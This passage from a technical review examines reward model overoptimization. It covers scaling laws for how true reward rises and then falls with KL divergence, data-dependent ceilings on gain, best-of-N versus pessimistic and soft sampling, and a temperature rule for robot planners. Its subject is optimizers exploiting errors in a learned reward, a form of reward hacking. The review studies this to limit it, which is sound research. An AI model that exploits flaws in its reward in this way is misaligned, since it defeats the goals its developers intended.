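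- d·(a − b·d) for best-of-N sampling,
- d·(a − b·log d) for PPO,

where a and b are fitted constants. (They write α and β, but β is the KL coefficient here.)

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e² (about 7.4) times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted their results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

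*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the PPO formula to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. It uses GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the learned reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, as the bound σ√(2K) does, although no simple formula fitted its growth well. The bound allows the true reward to fall but does not imply that it will. With independent normal errors, for example, the true reward keeps rising, so Gao and colleagues conclude that another kind of error must cause the decline they observed. They mainly blame responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

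Mroueh's bound on the gain in true reward subtracts a term for overestimation. The bound implies a decline in true reward only because Mroueh also assumes that the overestimate is at least proportional to a KL divergence.

For an exact Gibbs policy, the covariance formula does locate the peak, where the covariance of r* and r̂ reaches zero. Expanding the formula around π_ref gives a curve of the form a·d − b·d², where

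a = √2 · Corr_ref(r*, r̂) · sd_ref(r*)

and b can have either sign. Near π_ref, almost any reward error would therefore produce a curve like the one for best-of-N sampling. The expansion does not explain why the formula still holds at 10 nats.

### Model size, data and optimizer

Larger reward models led to less overoptimization. For PPO, the coefficient a hardly changed with reward model size, while b fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The fitted gain at 1 nat is exactly a, so the curves for all sizes nearly meet there and separate only at larger divergences.

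The number of comparisons had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised gold rewards, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

They also used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons in k rounds. If a and b stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up to d, the total gain is k times the one-round gain at distance d/k, and its peak is k times as high as with one round. This cannot hold for every k, and they expect the formula to fail when each round covers too short a distance.

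Policy size made little difference to overoptimization. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, with almost the same difference between learned and gold reward. The optimizer mattered much more. With PPO, the gold reward improved and then began to fall at far higher KL divergences than with best-of-N sampling. A KL budget that suits one optimizer can therefore be wrong for another, even with the same reward model. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against learned reward, though PPO reached a higher peak.

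### What a KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient β in one set of PPO runs. At a given divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher learned reward than runs without one, but their gold reward was no higher. The penalty only made the runs settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected the gold reward much as stopping early would.

The higher learned reward agrees with theory, since the Gibbs policy has the highest learned reward among policies with the same divergence, but no theorem guarantees that it also has the highest true reward among them. At equal divergence, the penalty increased the excess, although it could still reduce the final excess by keeping the divergence small.

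This result comes from a single combination of policy and reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy, so even the runs without a KL penalty had some regularization.

### A ceiling set by data and divergence

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula for the combined effect of the KL budget K and the number of comparisons n. (They write M for n.) In their model, there is a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normal with variance σ². Each response is admissible for a new prompt with probability p. The reference policy picks an admissible response without regard to its reward. For any other policy within the budget, they prove that

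gain in true reward ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pn)}).

The limit from the KL budget is the familiar σ√(2K), which applies because rewards under the reference policy are normal.

The limit from the data comes from counting responses. The n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, of which at most 2pn are admissible on average. The labels reveal nothing about any other response, so its expected reward stays at the average. Let Z be the amount by which the best compared and admissible response exceeds the average reward, or zero if none does. No policy can gain more than E[Z]. For any t > 0,

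E[exp(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pn)·exp(t²σ²/2),

because exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the corresponding exponentials for all these responses. By Jensen's inequality, E[Z] is then at most log(1 + 2pn)/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pn)).

For example, if p = 0.01 and n = 300,000, then log(1 + 2pn) is 8.7. With a budget of 4 nats, the gain is at most 2.8σ, and more comparisons cannot raise this limit. With any budget above 8.7 nats, the gain is at most 4.2σ, and collecting ten times as many comparisons raises that limit to at most 4.7σ.

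The bound holds however developers use the comparisons, with exact or Bradley–Terry labels. It is also nearly attainable. If labelers compare every pair among about √(2n) responses, developers learn the ranking of those responses, at least approximately. They can then draw about e^K of the admissible responses at random and keep the best. When K and p√(2n) are large, the gain from this method is close to σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2n))}), which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2.

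Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let the budget K grow like log(pn). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and they warn that a larger one risks overoptimization. The theorem supports only the claim about smaller budgets, because its upper bound stays constant, rather than falling, once K exceeds log(1 + 2pn). The reward estimate in their construction is the exact average of the true reward given the data. Under this estimate, every policy's expected learned reward equals its expected true reward, so no policy can exploit the estimate. A reward model fitted by maximum likelihood does not have this property.

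The recommended budget also depends on p, which nobody has measured for a language model. Changing p from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the budget by 4.6 nats.

### Testing the data ceiling

Aouad and colleagues then tested how the peak gain grows with n. The gold reward model was a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model. They trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 pairs of responses for each prompt. To evaluate these models, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and selected among them with the learned reward. They tried many values of N and kept the highest average gold reward.

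They fitted four formulas of the form a + b·f(n) to the peak gains. The table gives the R² for each, the share of the variation in peak gains the formula accounts for. "Tilting" means choosing among the 8,192 samples with probability proportional to exp(r̂/β), which approximates the Gibbs policy.

| Reward model | Labels | Selection | √(log n) | log n | √n | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
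| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The peak gain clearly grows much more slowly than √n. The evidence that it grows as √(log n) rather than log n is weaker. For the smallest reward model, the two fit almost equally well, and log n fits slightly better when labels are noisy. With exact labels, statistical tests favor √(log n) for the two larger models.

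None of the four formulas levels off, but the experiment cannot show that the gains keep growing. Even if the peak gains followed √(log n) exactly at the ten dataset sizes, a curve with a ceiling, of the form a + b·n^(−1/4), would still fit them with an R² of about 0.97.

The fits don't test the size of the predicted gain, because a and b are free parameters. They also don't test the advice on K, because they cover only the height of the peak and not the divergence at which it occurs. Developers would also find that peak harder to reach, since they have no gold reward for choosing N.

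The experiment shows that the formula can hold outside the model's assumptions. For four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores were skewed rather than normally distributed. The comparisons also contained none of the test prompts. If responses were independent, the learned reward would be useless on new responses, so the measured gains must come from generalization. The theory has to represent this generalization through p.

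Both selection methods in the experiment only choose among samples from the reference policy, without training a new one, so their divergence from it cannot exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human labels to future work.

### Why a larger N eventually hurts

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take the learned reward as given and bound the suboptimality gap, without the KL term, for one prompt. Let ε be the root-mean-square reward error under π_ref. Let C = 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref) measure coverage of the comparison policy π, and let rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Once N exceeds a multiple of C·log(R_max/ε), the gap of best-of-N sampling is at most of order

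R_max·C·log(R_max/ε)/N + ε√N.

The term with 1/N reflects the risk that none of the N samples is as good as a typical response from π. It shrinks as N grows. The term ε√N bounds the average reward error on selected responses. This bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because best-of-N sampling can make a response at most N times as likely as it is under π_ref.

With R_max = 1, C = 10, ε = 0.01 and all constants set to 1, the two terms are equal at N ≈ 277, where each is 0.17. At N = 8,192, the error term alone is 0.91.

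The growth with √N can occur in the worst case. Suppose that bad responses have a total reference probability of 1/N, and that the reward model overrates each by ε√N, just enough to rank them above all others. The root-mean-square error is only ε, but there is at least a 63% chance that N samples include a bad response, which best-of-N sampling then selects. For example, with N = 100 and ε = 0.01, the reward model overrates 1% of responses by 0.1.

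Even with the best N, best-of-N sampling has a worst-case gap of order ε^(2/3), while the lower bound for any algorithm is of order ε√C. If the density ratio of the comparison policy never exceeds C_max, best-of-N sampling can achieve a gap of order ε√C_max, up to a logarithmic factor, but C_max can be much larger than C.

Huang and colleagues reach the lower bound, up to a constant, with InferenceTimePessimism. This algorithm applies a chi-squared penalty like the one in χPO, but at inference time rather than during training. It draws N responses, computes a threshold λ from their learned rewards, and accepts a response with probability proportional to max(0, r̂ − λ). For a fixed β, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N, so extra samples do not weaken it. The algorithm needs roughly R_max/β samples, while sampling from the Gibbs policy in the same way can take exp(R_max/β).

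The experiments tested both methods with Phi-3-Mini on grade-school math (GSM8K), math and chemistry questions from MMLU, and harder problems from MATH. The true reward was whether the answer was correct, so no gold reward model was needed. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to Phi-3-Mini, with N = 8,192 for best-of-N sampling and the best β for the pessimistic algorithm.

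| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

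The clearest difference is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N sampling made the model worse. Many other differences are within the margin of error, which is about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the other two tasks. The comparison also favors the pessimistic algorithm, because Huang and colleagues tuned its β while keeping N fixed.

They suspect that the differences are small because the rewards are right-or-wrong. With such rewards, an optimal policy can give only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as π_ref. Its density ratio is then the same for every correct answer, so C_max equals C and best-of-N sampling has nearly the same guarantee as the pessimistic algorithm.

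The bound is still far too pessimistic about the better reward models. At N = 8,192, the error term is below 1 only if ε is below 0.011. None of these reward models is likely to predict correctness that precisely, yet three of the four raised accuracy on every task.

### Choosing among the samples at random

Developers can also limit exploitation by not always taking the highest-scoring sample. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyze soft best-of-N sampling, which chooses among N samples with probability proportional to exp(r̂/β). (They write β for 1/β.) The result approaches ordinary best-of-N sampling as β goes to zero and the Gibbs policy as N grows. Its KL divergence is at most

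log(N / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−R_max/β))),

which is never more than log N or R_max/β. For N = 8,192 and R_max = 1, the limit is 8.7 nats at β = 0.1 and 2.0 nats at β = 0.5.

Their bound on the gap, without the KL term, is

√E_β·(√C_r̂ + √C_r*) + R_max·√(2 log(1 + (C_r̂ − 1)/N)) + β·log C_r*.

C_r̂ is one over the reference probability of the responses with the highest learned reward, and C_r* is the same for the true reward. E_β is β·log E_ref[exp((r̂ − r*)²/β)], which approaches the mean squared error as β grows and the largest squared error as β goes to zero. A larger β therefore reduces the harm from rare, large errors, but it also makes the selection less strict, which increases the last term.

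Aminian and colleagues point out that their bound stays finite as N grows, unlike ε√N. For ordinary best-of-N sampling, however, the limit is never below twice the largest reward error, so it is no tighter than the bound from an elementary argument. In the example of a worthless response with a reference probability of one in a million, the bound at β = 0.1 is at least 47, although no reward exceeds 1.

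An experiment by Aminian and colleagues supports the general idea. They sampled responses from a 1-billion-parameter Olmo-2 model and used another language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, the responses got worse at large N, and smoothing reduced the decline.

### A temperature rule for robot planners

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, November 2026) reports a test that comes closer to using a bound as a practical tool. The test uses simulated robots that plan with a reward learned from comparisons. At each step, the planner makes 256 noisy copies of a plan proposed by a policy that imitates earlier behavior. It scores the copies with the learned reward, weights them by exp(r̂/β), and executes the first action of their weighted average. These are the weights of a Gibbs policy over the 256 plans with a uniform reference policy.

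Let s be the standard deviation of the reward error across the plans, and let χ² be the divergence of the weights from uniform. As in the earlier chi-squared bounds,

gain in true reward ≥ gain in learned reward − s·√χ².

Bakshi and Bose prove that weights proportional to max(0, r̂ − c) maximize the right-hand side, with β chosen so that β√χ² = s. The planner can compute β√χ² from its own weights, but s must be supplied separately. If s is at least as large as the standard deviation of the learned scores, no search can guarantee an improvement, and the rule weights all plans equally.

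Bakshi and Bose checked the rule at 2,042 recorded states. With the true value of s, the selected plan's expected reward was never lower than the average plan's. Developers do not know s, and estimates based on disagreement within an ensemble of five reward models were too low by a factor of up to 2.8. Bakshi and Bose therefore estimated s from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, ranked by true reward.

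The table gives the average true return over whole episodes. "Hard search" uses exponential weights with β = 0.01.

| Planner | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate-slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Hard search, learned reward | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
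| Temperature rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The rule did better than hard search on the learned reward in every column, but it did better than the imitating policy only on Hopper, and only by a small margin. With human labels, it never searched. The bound was therefore useful mainly for avoiding harm, and the rule restricted search too much on another task where hard search helped.

Ranking the 100 pairs by true reward also gave the robot an advantage it would lack in deployment. When the person who had labeled the training comparisons ranked the pairs instead, the robot opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs. Correcting for pairs the person could not tell apart raised this to 10 of 10. The guarantee covers the choice among plans at one step, not errors that build up over an episode.

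In these experiments, the true return within each task was close to a·d − b·d², with an R² between 0.79 and 0.99. It peaked at about 1.4 nats on HalfCheetah and 1.0 nats on Hopper. On the drawer and plate-slide tasks, it fell from the start. Chi-squared and exponential weights gave similar returns at equal divergence. Bakshi and Bose conclude that chi-squared weights helped mainly by moving the policy less, which resembles what Gao and colleagues found for the KL penalty.

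The initial slope a grew roughly linearly with log n for the drawer and became positive at about 1,200 labels. For plate-slide, it was still negative at 2,000 labels.

### Predictions and measurements

The table compares the measurements with analyses of the full best response and with bounds that include K or β.

| | Best-response analysis | Bounds that include K or β | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
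| Shape of the curve | Only the endpoint | Learned reward rises at most like √K if its tails are light; true reward may fall | Learned reward rises roughly like √K; true reward usually rises and then falls, but sometimes falls from the start |
| Location of the peak | No prediction | Where the covariance of r* and r̂ reaches zero; Aouad and colleagues suggest K of order log(pn) | Depends on the optimizer and task, but hardly on policy size |
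| Dependence on data | Gap shrinks like 1/√n with full coverage, but may not shrink without it | Gain limited by √(log n); regularized gap shrinks like 1/(βn) or 1/√n | Little benefit below about 2,000 comparisons in one setup; in another, the peak grew like √(log n) or log n |
| Effect of β | None, since there is no penalty | Smaller β allows a larger K; the Gibbs policy has the highest learned reward at its K | With PPO, a penalty raised the learned reward at a given K but not the true reward |

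Best-response analysis describes the robot planners' hard search reasonably well, since their true return often fell far below the imitating policy's. It would mislead a developer using the better reward models on math problems, where selecting the best of 8,192 answers still helped. Bounds that include K allow for both outcomes but don't predict which will occur.

The bounds predict the shape of measured overoptimization much better than its magnitude. Several guarantees for the plain reward estimate contain a factor of exp(R_max/β). If developers normalize rewards to unit variance, as Ziegler and colleagues did, a reward range of 6 is plausible.

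| β | exp(R_max/β), R_max = 1 | exp(R_max/β), R_max = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 403 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 10²⁶ |
| 0.03 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10¹³⁰ |

This factor means that the offline bound with single-policy coverage would require more than 10²¹ comparisons at β = 0.02, even for rewards between 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues' reward models started to become useful after about 2,000 comparisons. The theorem covers the worst reward error that its assumptions allow and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Typical errors are milder, and PPO stops well short of the optimum.

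The bounds are tighter when they use the divergence that a policy actually reaches, but they are still loose. For best-of-N sampling, the density ratio is at most N, whatever the range of rewards. At N = 60,000, the bound on the average error is 245 times the root-mean-square error under π_ref.

The most accurate quantitative prediction came from an equation rather than a bound. Bakshi and Bose calculated the initial slope with the formula a = √2 · Corr_ref(r*, r̂) · sd_ref(r*), using values measured on the planner's proposals. The calculated slope was within 6% of the measured slope in 11 of 13 settings. Developers normally cannot measure the correlation in this formula because it requires the true reward, and accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor substitute for it. One reward model for the drawer task ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its correlation with the true reward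 on the planner's proposals was only 0.07.
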